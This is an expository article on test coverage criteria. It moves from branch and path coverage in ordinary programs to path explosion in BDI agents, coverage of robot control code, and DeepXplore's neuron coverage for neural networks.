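# Test coverage for learned policies and for explicit branching plans

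## Coverage criteria, plans and learned policies

In software engineering, test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. Engineers usually state it as a percentage. If a program has fifty branches and the tests took forty of them, branch coverage is 80%. The figure matters most to the person who must approve a system for use and wants to know how much of its behaviour has been tested. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, counted this among the most important problems in the field and found almost no industry standards for it. She cited an earlier complaint that testers typically stopped when the schedule ran out or when all their tests passed.

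A written program or plan contains the items that a coverage measure counts. A neural network learns its behaviour from training data and comes with no such list. Researchers have been proposing substitutes since 2017, and Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, found 89 papers on the subject. Most of the vocabulary in those papers comes from older work on ordinary programs.

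### Criteria and requirements

Pezzè and Young (2007) define a test case as a set of inputs, the conditions under which the system runs, and a criterion for pass or fail. A test suite is the set of test cases that a tester runs. To measure how thorough a suite is, the tester needs a coverage criterion, which the textbook authors Ammann and Offutt define as "a rule or collection of rules that impose specific test requirements" on a set of tests. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition, which also says that the rules must describe the requirements completely and unambiguously. A test requirement is a single thing the suite must do, such as run a particular line of code. Coverage is the fraction of the requirements that the suite satisfies.

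A coverage percentage means little without knowing which criterion was used. *Introduction to Software Testing* (Johnson-Matthews, 2024), a set of university course slides, illustrates this with jelly beans that come in six flavours and four colours. Tasting a lemon, a pistachio, a pear and a tangerine bean covers four of the six flavours (67%) but all four colours (100%).

### Statements, branches and paths

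Three coverage criteria for ordinary programs recur throughout the literature, and a six-line program is enough to show how they differ. The program computes how long a delivery van needs to travel a given distance, and it lowers the van's speed in rain and near a school.

```
1  speed = 30
2  if raining:
3      speed = speed - 10
4  if school_nearby:
5      speed = speed - 20
6  return distance / speed
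```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run, and this program has six. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests have taken. The decisions on lines 2 and 4 can each come out true or false, so there are four branches. Path coverage is the share of complete routes from start to end that the tests have taken. The two decisions can combine in any way, so there are also four paths. When the program is drawn as a graph, each transfer of control is an edge, so some authors call full branch coverage "all-edges" and full path coverage "all-paths".

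The program has a defect. In rain and near a school the speed drops to zero, and line 6 divides by it.

| Test suite | Statements | Branches | Paths | Crash found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test: rain and school | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Yes |
| Two tests: rain only, school only | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | No |
| Four tests: every combination | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Yes |

One coverage criterion subsumes another if every test suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, because a suite that takes every edge of the graph also visits every node, and path coverage subsumes branch coverage. Johnson-Matthews calls subsumption a "rough but useful approximation" of a criterion's ability to reveal faults. The approximation fails in the table, where the single test in the first row finds the crash without full branch coverage,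 while the two tests in the second row reach full branch coverage and miss the crash. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey of two decades of research, Zhu, Hall and May (1997) report a general proof by Frankl and Weyuker that a subsuming criterion is not always better at detecting faults.

Path coverage was certain to find the crash, but the number of paths soon becomes too large to test. Suppose the program ran lines 1 to 5 again for every street on a route. Each street would multiply the number of paths by four, so ten streets would give 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, and a program with no limit on the length of the route would have infinitely many. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues judge the criterion too strong to be useful for most programs. Testers get round the problem by covering only some of the paths, for example those that go through each loop at most a chosen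 number of times.

Some requirements are impossible to meet. If a programmer added a check for speeds above 30 after line 3, no input could make it true, so its true branch would be an infeasible requirement. Weyuker pointed out that a tester who has exercised 80% of the branches therefore does not know whether to keep looking for inputs that reach the other 20% or whether none exist. No general procedure can determine this for every program. In two groups of programs that Weyuker measured in later work, on average 49% and 56% of the paths that one strict criterion required were infeasible.

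### Oracles, faults and mutants

Coverage records that a line ran, but checking whether the result was right requires a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. A detailed specification can serve as an oracle. Without one, a person has to judge the outputs, which according to Barr and colleagues is the situation of most testers in industry.

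For a system that acts over time, the oracle has to evaluate a whole run. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines such an oracle for policies that act in a simulator. Each test case consists of a starting state and a key that fixes every random event, so the test always runs the same way. The oracle checks the record of states, actions and rewards against a failure criterion, such as breaching a safety requirement, and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure.

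A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is a wrong result that a test can show. In the van program, the fault is that two subtractions can bring the speed to zero, and the failure is the crash. The distinction matters when counting them, because one fault can cause thousands of failures.

Nobody knows how many faults a real program contains, so researchers often add their own. A mutant is a copy of the program with one added defect, such as a plus sign in place of the minus on line 3. A test with rain, no school and a distance of 60 gives 3 hours on the original and 1.5 on the mutant. This difference exposes the defect, and testers say that the test has killed the mutant. A suite without rain never runs line 3, so it cannot kill this mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a suite kills, leaving out those that behave like the original on every input.

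### What a criterion should satisfy

In a critique of NeuraL Coverage, a measure for neural networks, Kim and colleagues name three properties that any coverage measure should have and that, in their view, this one lacks. Coverage must be monotonic, meaning that adding tests never lowers it. It must not depend on the order in which the tests run. It must also have a known maximum, so that the tester can tell when to stop.

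Checking items off a fixed, finite list has all three properties: checked items stay checked, the order doesn't matter, and the list has an end. Infeasible items can keep a tester from reaching that end, and Kim and colleagues concede that full coverage is often impractical even for conventional software, where developers aim for a reasonable level instead.

Weyuker showed why a test adequacy criterion cannot also require the program to pass the tests. Suppose a suite is adequate under such a rule, but the program fails on some input outside it. By monotonicity, the suite stays adequate when that input is added, but the rule does not allow an adequate suite to contain a failing input. Under the rule, no program with a fault anywhere could count as adequately tested, however thorough its tests. Weyuker therefore kept correctness out of the definition of adequacy, so a coverage figure does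 not show how many tests passed.

### Written plans and trained networks

An explicit plan is a written list of the actions to take under each foreseen condition. A plan for a delivery robot might have it return to the depot if the battery is below 20%, and otherwise wait one minute at any obstacle before trying another street. Anyone can read and count the conditions before the robot moves, and ask whether each is sensible.

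A learned policy also maps situations to actions, but training produces the mapping. If the policy is a neural network, it has layers of neurons, small computing units that each take numbers from the previous layer and output one number. Training adjusts the weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects the next. Guo and colleagues contrast the explicit control logic of conventional software with decisions that are implicit in a network's structure and parameters.

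A common type of neuron is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b)

If a neuron has weights of 2 for rain and −1 for a school, and a constant of −0.5, then rain alone gives 1.5, so the neuron is on. A school alone gives −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron is off.

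The code that carries out this arithmetic has hardly any decisions in it, and every input passes through the same weights, so ordinary code coverage is useless here. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code but pushed fewer than 10% of the neurons above the threshold they had set. They proposed counting the neurons above the threshold instead. They argued that although a network has no explicit branches, a neuron with an output of zero has no influence on the neurons after it, so on and off are somewhat like the true and false outcomes of a branch. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a programmer meant line 2 of the van program to be about rain and a tester can compare the line with that intention, but a neuron's on-state has no stated purpose to compare it with. Pei and colleagues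 themselves note that a network's rules are mostly unknown even to its developers.

Networks also fail on adversarial examples, a kind of failure with no close counterpart in the van program. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, typically a photograph with changes too small for a person to see. According to Kim and colleagues, most studies of coverage for networks judge a criterion by how it responds to such inputs, although "fault" can equally refer to ordinary mispredictions, coding errors or badly chosen training settings. In the stricter terms above, a misclassified photograph is a failure, and the fault that causes it lies in the weights or the training data. A thousand adversarial examples may all stem from the same fault.

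### Four questions for any coverage figure

The items that testers count when they measure coverage can come from the code, the specification, or the situations in which people will use the system. Weyuker was wary of letting expected use decide what to test, because people tend to end up using features they were supposedly "never going to" need. If testers had tried a program only for certain environments, she wanted the specification to record the restriction.

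Infeasible requirements and endless loops can each make 100% coverage impossible. When nobody can tell which requirements are infeasible, the maximum achievable coverage is unknown.

A program can pass a test suite with 100% coverage and still contain errors. In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart hoped for a criterion strong enough that any program that passed an adequate suite would be free of errors. Zhu and colleagues recount that a proof soon showed no computable criterion could meet the conditions Goodenough and Gerhart had set. In the van program, four tests with positive distances can cover all four paths, but even after the crash is fixed, they would not reveal that a negative distance produces a negative travel time.

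Only experiments can show whether test suites with more coverage find more faults, and early ones gave mixed results. In 1993, Frankl and Weiss generated large numbers of suites for nine small programs. The chance of exposing an error clearly depended on branch coverage across its whole range in only four of the programs. Later studies often report a Spearman correlation, which measures how well the ranking of suites by coverage agrees with their ranking by faults found. It runs from +1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, and 0 means that neither tends to rise or fall with the other.

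## Explicit plans: counting the branches and paths to test

A vehicle has an obstacle x metres ahead, and x can be anything from 0 to 10. The plan for this situation is short:

```
if x < 3:
    brake
else:
    drive
```

Drawn as a tree, the plan has one decision and two leaves, which are endpoints that each hold an action. A test at x = 1 follows the path to "brake" and a test at x = 5 follows the path to "drive", so the two tests give full path coverage.

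The two tests show which action the plan chooses at all of the infinitely many distances between 0 and 10, because the plan uses x only to compare it with 3. If it brakes at x = 1, it also brakes at 0.2 and 2.9, where the comparison has the same result. The action is constant within a leaf, so one test per leaf is enough. This reasoning depends on the written condition, which shows the tester where one leaf ends and the other begins. A neural network trained to follow the same rule has no such written condition.

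### What full path coverage leaves open

Suppose the vehicle should brake at any distance below 4 metres, but the plan's author wrote 3 by mistake. The right plan and the wrong one both brake at x = 1 and drive at x = 5, so the two tests pass. The plans differ only from 3 metres up to 4, and a tester picking distances at random would hit that range once in ten tries on average. Path coverage doesn't require a test there, because x = 3.5 follows the same path as x = 5 in the wrong plan.

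A tester who has read the plan can do better by testing on both sides of the written threshold. At x = 3 the plan drives, which is wrong if the threshold should be 4. At x = 2.9 it brakes, which is wrong if the threshold should be 2. These tests don't increase path coverage, and they can reveal a wrong threshold only if the test oracle gets the right answer from a source other than the plan.

A missing branch is harder to find. On a wet road the vehicle may need to brake at 6 metres, but the plan has no branch for rain. Coverage counts only the branches in the plan, so two tests on a dry road score 100%. Leaving conditions out makes full coverage easier to reach because there are fewer leaves to visit.

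The tests also do not check what happens after the plan has chosen an action. A vehicle that moves at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v<sup>2</sup>/(2a) to stop. At 5 metres per second, slowing by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 2.5 metres. If an obstacle appears 2.9 metres ahead, the vehicle stops with 0.4 metres to spare. If it appears 1 metre ahead, the vehicle brakes as planned and hits it. Both cases belong to the same leaf, so the plan chooses the same action, but the outcomes differ. The test at x = 1 therefore passes if the oracle checks only the chosen action, but fails if the oracle checks for collisions.

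### Formulas for trees, sequences and loops

Larger plans need more tests, and how many more depends on their shape. If every decision in a tree has b outcomes, the first decision leads to b further decisions, those lead to b<sup>2</sup>, and a tree with d levels of decisions has b<sup>d</sup> leaves. Three levels of yes/no decisions give 8 leaves, and ten levels give 1,024.

Covering every path in a plan also covers every branch. In a tree, covering every branch also covers every path, because the last branch before each leaf lies on only one path. Branch coverage and path coverage therefore both need b<sup>d</sup> tests in a tree with b branches at each decision and d decisions on each path.

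In many plans, the two branches of each check rejoin before the next check. A vehicle might switch on its lights if it is dark, then start the wipers if it is raining, then close the windows if it is cold. Each check doubles the number of paths but adds only two branches, so a plan with n such checks has 2<sup>n</sup> paths and 2n branches. Two tests can cover all the branches, one in which every check is true and one in which every check is false. With 30 checks, these two tests would cover all 60 branches but only 2 of the 1,073,741,824 paths.

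| Plan | Branches | Paths | Fewest tests to cover all branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking plan | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten yes/no checks in sequence | 20 | 1,024 | 2 |
| The same ten checks as a tree | 2,046 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The last two rows can describe the same behaviour. An author can turn a sequence into a tree by writing out the second check twice, once under each outcome of the first, and duplicating each later check in the same way. The vehicle would act identically and the number of paths would stay the same, but full branch coverage would take 1,024 tests instead of two. A branch coverage figure therefore depends partly on how the author laid out the plan. The figure of two tests assumes that all the checks can be true together and false together. A plan that checks both whether it is dark and whether the sun is shining would need more.

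Loops remove the upper limit on the number of paths, as they did for a van route of any length. If the vehicle consults even the simple braking plan ten times a second, it makes 600 decisions in a minute, which gives 2<sup>600</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>180</sup>, sequences of braking and driving. Most of these cannot occur, since an obstacle 9 metres away is not 1 metre away a tenth of a second later. But the plan does not include this physical restriction, so we cannot tell from the plan alone how many sequences are feasible.

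Replanning has a similar effect. If a robot responds to a failed step by choosing other steps, those can fail too, so the number of paths is unlimited unless the number of attempts is capped.

### Agents that choose among prewritten plans

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, worked out how fast the number of paths grows in belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a well-known family of programs. A BDI agent has beliefs about its surroundings, goals to achieve, and a library of plans that programmers wrote in advance. Each plan specifies the goal it serves, a condition under which it applies, and a series of steps. Each step is either an action or a further goal, for which the agent must again choose a plan.

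In one of their examples, an agent wants to get home and has three plans:

- If a train is due soon, walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it and walk home.
- If it is dry and the agent has a bicycle, cycle home.
- In any circumstances, walk to the bus stop, check that buses are running, catch one and walk home.

If the train is late, the second step of the train plan fails. The agent then gives up that plan and tries another one that applies. It abandons the goal only when no untried plan is left.

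Winikoff and Cranefield measured how hard such a program is to test by the number of tests needed for full path coverage. They chose this demanding criterion partly because an agent's past affects what its plans do. For example, catching a bus can go differently after a failed attempt to catch a train than it would as a first choice. They also argued that path coverage is considered impractical mainly because of loops, and the programs they analysed have none.

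### Counting paths through a goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree shows all of an agent's options for one goal. The goal is at the top, with the plans that could achieve it below and each plan's subgoals below that plan. The agent achieves a goal by completing one of the plans under it, and completes a plan by achieving all of its subgoals.

Winikoff and Cranefield first counted the successful paths for an agent that never retries. They assumed a regular tree in which every goal has j plans and every plan above the bottom level has k subgoals. The depth d is the number of layers of goals. At depth 1, the agent picks one of j plans that have no subgoals, so there are j paths. At greater depths it picks one of j plans and then achieves k subgoals one after another, each of which it can achieve in n(d − 1) ways. Alternatives add up and steps in sequence multiply, which gives:

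n(1) = j

n(d) = j × n(d − 1)<sup>k</sup>

With two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, the count is 2 at depth 1, 2 × 2<sup>2</sup> = 8 at depth 2, and 2 × 8<sup>2</sup> = 128 at depth 3. A tester could run that many tests in an afternoon. The paper also gives 128 for this tree, which contains 21 goals and 42 plans.

### What retrying does to the count

Retrying after failure greatly increases the number of paths, as the journey home shows. Assume that all three plans can apply at any time and that any step can fail. Without retries there are three successful paths, one per plan, but with retries there are 69. In 3 of them the first plan works, in 18 one plan fails before another works, and in 48 two plans fail before the last one works. In another 96 paths all three plans fail. The numbers are high because the agent can try the plans in any order, and a plan with four steps can fail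 in four places.

The same reasoning gives a formula for a goal with two plans. Let s be the number of ways in which each plan can succeed and f the number of ways in which it can fail. The agent has two choices for the first plan. That plan succeeds in s ways, or it fails in f ways and the other plan then succeeds in s ways. The number of successful paths is therefore:

2 × (s + f × s) = 2s(1 + f)

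In Winikoff and Cranefield's smallest tree, each plan at the bottom consists of one action, which can succeed in one way and fail in one way, so s and f are both 1. A goal at depth 1 therefore has 4 successful paths. It also has 2 failed paths, because both plans must fail and the agent can try them in either order.

A plan one level up has an action, a subgoal, an action, a second subgoal and a final action. It can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at the first action (1 way), the first subgoal (2), the middle action (4), the second subgoal (4 × 2 = 8) or the last action (16), for a total of 31 ways. The goal above it then has 2 × 16 × 32 = 1,024 successful paths. One more level raises the number of successful paths to 6,332,669,231,104, compared with 128 without retries. Testing all 6.3 trillion at a thousand per second would take about 200 years.

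| Plans per goal (j) | Subgoals per plan (k) | Depth (d) | Goals in the tree | Successful paths without retries | Successful paths with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 128 | 6.33 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 91 | 1,594,323 | 1.02 × 10<sup>107</sup> |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 259 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 1.82 × 10<sup>157</sup> |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 157 | 10,460,353,203 | 3.13 × 10<sup>184</sup> |

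These figures still assume that the agent remembers which plans it has tried. If it could choose the same failed plan again, the number of paths would be infinite.

Programmers accept this growth because retrying greatly reduces the chance of failure. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated that chance for a tree with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and a depth of 4, in which each action fails 5% of the time. The agent fails to achieve its main goal in 98% of runs without retries and in fewer than 1% with them. The low failure rate also makes testing harder, because failed paths outnumber successful ones in all four trees but testers seldom get to observe them.

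### How realistic the numbers are

Winikoff and Cranefield concede that real agents do not have perfectly regular trees, so they applied their method to a business-process system at Daimler, whose published tree has 57 goals in an irregular arrangement. Without retries, the tree has 294,912 successful paths. With retries, the number is between about 10<sup>12</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on whether each plan at the bottom contains one action or four. The number with retries is far lower than for most of the regular trees, but still far more than anyone could test.

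The number of paths stays very large even without those that contain unrealistically many failures, which arguably make up most of the total. For the tree with 91 goals, Winikoff and Cranefield counted only the paths in which at most a tenth of the actions fail, and found about 8.7 × 10<sup>47</sup> successful ones.

They then asked whether ordinary programs of the same size have as many paths. They measured size by the number of actions in the agent and statements in the program, leaving loops out of both. An ordinary program has the most paths when its statements form groups of three and each run executes one statement from each group, so that each group triples the number of paths. A program with 62 statements can have 20 such groups and one pair, which gives 2 × 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 7 billion paths. The smallest BDI tree, which also has 62 actions, has about 900 times as many successful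 paths.

The comparison favours the argument for the ordinary program, because few programs come close to the maximum of 7 billion paths. The 8,448 possible programs with seven statements have at most 12 paths each, and 4.4 on average.

Winikoff and Cranefield concluded that testing cannot establish that a whole BDI system is correct. Testing each subgoal separately does not solve the problem, because it is hard to reproduce every situation in which the agent might pursue it. Smaller trees or a ban on retries would reduce the number of paths to test, but would also reduce the flexibility and robustness that people build such agents to get.

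Even a test suite that covered every path would need an oracle to judge each run, because an agent can achieve its goal and still behave wrongly. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that succeeds in turning every light at a junction green.

### Covering every edge instead

Covering every edge is a weaker criterion than covering every path, and it requires far fewer tests. In *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, Winikoff (2016) calculated how many tests would take every edge at least once in the same four trees. The smallest tree needs 78 tests and the other three need between 808 and 4,767. The tree that needs 808 tests has 259 goals and more than 10<sup>157</sup> paths.

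*BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) gives higher figures for these trees, about double in most cases. The short version of the paper does not explain the change. An automated test suite could still run that many tests. Winikoff also found that banning retries, which drastically cuts the number of paths, makes little difference to the number of tests needed to cover all edges.

The 2017 work also corrected an unfairness in the earlier comparison, where BDI agents could recover from failure but ordinary programs could not. Winikoff added exception handlers to the programs, meaning code that runs when other code fails. Studies of real object-oriented programs had found that handlers make up between 0.25% and 1% of statements, and he used 1%.

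| Actions or statements | BDI agent, 2016 figure | BDI agent, 2017 figure | Ordinary program without handlers | Ordinary program with 1% handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 78 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 363 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 808 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 4,767 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

The figures for ordinary programs are again the highest possible for their size. By the 2017 count, the BDI agent needs more tests in three of the four cases, but the ordinary program with 776 statements can need over four times as many. The claim that BDI agents are harder to test is therefore weaker when tests must cover every edge than when they must cover every path.

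A test suite that covers all edges can miss failures that depend on the agent's history. In the journey home, suppose the bicycle is outside the office where the agent starts. In one test, the agent successfully cycles home straight away. In others, the train plan fails and the bus plan succeeds, or the bus plan fails and the bicycle plan succeeds while the agent is still near the office. None of these tests shows what happens when the agent walks to the station, finds the train delayed and then decides to cycle. The bicycle plan still applies because the agent has a bicycle, but the bicycle is at the office. Whether an all-edges suite includes this case depends on how finely the graph separates one failure from another, and no such suite has to include every longer history. For this reason, Winikoff calls all-edges a minimum requirement and suggests that path coverage may suit agents better.

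### Coverage of real robot code

These calculations give the number of tests a plan needs in theory. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) reports how much of two robot control programs its tests reached. The tests ran the real control code in a simulator that modelled the robot, the people and the surroundings.

In the first program, a humanoid robot hands legs to a person assembling a table. The person asks for a leg, the robot holds one out, and the person signals readiness. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is holding the leg, has a hand near it and is looking at it. The code has 264 executable lines and is written as a list of 14 states with 22 transitions between them. In the second program, which has 265 lines, a robot brings food, clears the table and checks the fridge and the taps in a flat where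 a small dog lives.

Here BDI agents are used differently, to generate tests. The researchers built agents that imitated the person, the sensors and the robot, and recorded what the agents did as a script for the simulation. For the table task they could switch 38 beliefs on or off, which allows 2<sup>38</sup>, or about 275 billion, combinations. They selected combinations that produced 131 scripts, then filled in details such as the position of the person's head at random to obtain 160 tests. For comparison, they generated 160 tests at random and another 160 with a model checker, which searches a simplified model of the system for a run with a required property. They ran 50 tests from each method on the home-care program.

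The tests from the BDI agents covered the most code. Their accumulated coverage levelled off at 92% for the table program, leaving about 21 lines that never ran, and at 86% for the home-care program, leaving about 37. These figures are reported as branch coverage, but the tool recorded executed lines.

Tests with higher coverage did not always find more failures, and studies of ordinary software also report a weak link between the two. The table robot must not give a leg to a person who is not ready, and only the BDI agents' tests exposed violations of this rule, in 2 of 160 runs. The robot must also never close its hand when the person is too close. The random tests exposed 31 violations of that rule, compared with 4 for the BDI agents' tests and 2 for the model checker's.

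### Why coverage stopped at 92% and 86%

Araiza-Illan and colleagues call 92% the highest coverage possible for the table program, but they do not identify the missing lines or explain either shortfall. Many single tests of the table program reached 92%, and the rest of the suite did not raise coverage further. The suite also included all 14 types of interaction the researchers had listed, from four successful requests to a person who gets bored and leaves. If the missing lines were merely rare, some of the 160 tests would probably have run a few of them. More likely, no test of this kind could reach them, either because no input can or because the simulator never creates the necessary situation.

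It is less clear why some of the home-care program's code did not run. The robot fell over when it collided with the dog and could not get up, so it completed neither the current task nor any later one. The researchers blame these falls for the low number of requirements and interactions that the tests checked. The falls may also have kept some code from running, but the researchers do not say so.

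Earlier work by the same group shows that a gap in coverage can have several causes. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) tested a simpler program in which the robot hands over a single object. The lines that release the object never ran in 100 random tests, or in another 100 that always activated the robot at the start. Those lines run only if the person gives two signals in the right order and then satisfies all three sensors. Tests that the researchers derived from a model of the task did reach the lines, and four such tests were enough to check every requirement. The gap here came from the choice of tests, but the researchers note that gaps can also occur because the program has a bug, the stated requirements are inaccurate, or the test setup can't exercise everything the program can do.

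Some lists contain items that tests should not reach. For the handover task, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, combined 11 things the person might do with 3 possible responses by the robot. Of the 33 combinations, 13 should never occur if the code is correct. For example, the robot should not release an object to someone who never activated the robot. A correct program could therefore cover at most 20 of the 33 combinations, or 61%, and any higher coverage would have revealed a fault.

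## DeepXplore's neuron coverage and the 2020 experiment that tested it

Araiza-Illan and colleagues could tell that 8% of their table program never ran because the program had a fixed number of lines. For neural networks, Pei and colleagues counted neurons instead of lines, a measure they called neuron coverage. They presented it as the first coverage measure based on a network's internals. They built it into DeepXplore, a tool that generates test inputs and finds wrong answers without human labelling.

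Developers at the time usually tested a network by setting aside a random part of their labelled data and measuring accuracy on it. Pei and colleagues objected that such a sample rarely contains unusual combinations of features. They give the example of a network that tells cars from faces but mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Few random photographs show clowns, so testing on them would almost never reveal the error.

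### Code coverage and neuron coverage on the same tests

For each of 15 networks, Pei and colleagues drew ten random inputs from the test data. These inputs ran 100% of each network's code but pushed only 0.3% to 33.1% of its neurons above a threshold of 0.75.

Neuron coverage depends on what the test images contain, whereas code coverage cannot show whether the tests of a digit-reading network include a 7. In one such network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. A test suite with several digits therefore tends to cover more neurons than an equally large suite of 7s.

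### The formula and its threshold

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. If N is the set of neurons, T the test suite and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, then:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper says "for all x" instead of "for at least one x", but the paper's text and experiments use "at least one". Under the printed version, adding a test could never raise coverage and might lower it. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a paper on another way of generating tests, gives the usual requirement that each hidden neuron be activated by at least one test.

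The tester chooses the threshold, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Here are the outputs of four neurons on two images:

| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 | Covered at t = 0? | Covered at t = 0.5? | Covered at t = 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes | No | No |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |

The same two images give a coverage of 75%, 50% or 25% depending on the threshold, and nothing in the network determines which threshold is right.

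Some layers produce much larger numbers than others, so Pei and colleagues rescaled the outputs where necessary by subtracting the lowest output in the layer and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. On every input, the highest output in a rescaled layer becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. A neuron whose own output has not changed can therefore cross the threshold because the highest output in its layer has fallen.

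Activating neuron D may be an infeasible requirement. Two images failed to activate it, but another image might. Pei and colleagues found some neurons very hard to activate in the fully connected layers of their image networks, where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. They excluded those layers when they measured how long DeepXplore took to reach 100% coverage, which was between 7 seconds and a little over 3 minutes, depending on the network.

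### How DeepXplore generates a test

DeepXplore needs at least two networks built or trained separately for the same task, which together serve as the test oracle. If one network would steer a car left and another would steer it right on the same picture, at least one is probably wrong, so DeepXplore can find a likely error without anyone labeling the picture.

The tool starts from an ordinary input that all the networks classify alike, such as a photograph of a red car. It picks one network at random and tries to change that network's answer while the others keep theirs. It also picks a neuron that no test has activated so far and tries to activate it. A single score combines these aims:

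score = (the other networks' confidence in "car") − λ<sub>1</sub> × (the chosen network's confidence in "car") + λ<sub>2</sub> × (the neuron's output)

The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the importance of each aim. Suppose two networks are both 0.9 confident that the picture shows a car, and the neuron's output is 0. With λ<sub>1</sub> = 1 and λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, the score is 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0. If a change to the picture lowers the chosen network's confidence to 0.3 and the other's to 0.8, and raises the neuron's output to 0.6, the score becomes 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.56. The chosen network now assigns a higher probability to a face than to a car.

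DeepXplore finds such changes by gradient ascent. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the score would rise if that pixel became brighter. DeepXplore changes the picture slightly in the direction that raises the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Unlike training, which uses gradients to adjust the weights, DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

Without limits, this process could produce pictures that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues therefore let DeepXplore change an image only by making the whole picture lighter or darker, covering one rectangle, or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, the tool could add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions and components but not remove any, so that the app would still work. Once the networks disagree, DeepXplore saves the input, updates the list of covered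 neurons and moves on to the next starting input.

Because DeepXplore uses disagreement between networks as its oracle, it misses any mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues considered such shared mistakes unlikely when different developers had trained the networks independently. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, observed them in practice, and also found that the method reported some correct behaviour as an error. They add that many tasks do not have several accurate networks to compare, and that developers with the same training may build the same errors into their networks.

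### The failures it found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks for each of five tasks, starting from 2,000 random inputs per network and using a threshold of 0.

| Task | Neurons in each network | Disagreements found per network | Neurons covered by ten random inputs (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 52 to 268 | 827 to 1,968 | 25.7% to 33.1% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 14,888 to 94,059 | 1,969 to 1,996 | 0.3% to 1.5% |
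| Steering a car (Udacity) | 844 to 1,560 | 1,720 to 1,930 | 2.5% to 3.9% |
| Malicious PDF files | 402 to 802 | 789 to 1,253 | 17.3% to 19.8% |
| Malicious Android apps | 102 to 402 | 2,000 | 10% to 28.6% |

In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same photograph. DeepXplore found an average of one such input per second on a laptop.

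These figures count failures rather than faults, but the generated inputs are useful for repair. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images to the training data of three digit-recognition networks, labelled each image by majority vote among the networks, and trained them for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images.

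### What the coverage term contributed

The failures do not by themselves show that neuron coverage is worth pursuing, because DeepXplore also searches for disagreement directly. Pei and colleagues separated the two aims in three pairs of runs on digits. They set λ<sub>2</sub> to 0 in one run of each pair, which removes neuron coverage from the score, and to 1 in the other.

| Pair of runs | Neuron coverage without and with the term | Failures without and with the term | Average distance from the original image |
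|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% and 70.6% | 871 and 776 | 237.9 and 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% and 67.8% | 789 and 680 | 194.6 and 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% and 70.2% | 734 and 658 | 170.8 and 182.7 |

The search found 10% to 14% fewer failures when it also pursued coverage. Pei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a high count means little, since tiny changes to one failing image can produce any number of others with the same cause. They think the coverage term leads the search to more varied failures.

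The evidence for variety is the last column, which adds up how much every pixel has changed from the original. This is a poor measure of variety here because these runs could only make the whole image lighter or darker, so a larger total mainly means a larger change in brightness. An image that is much too dark may fail for the same reason as one that is slightly too dark, so the runs don't show whether the extra coverage exposed any additional faults.

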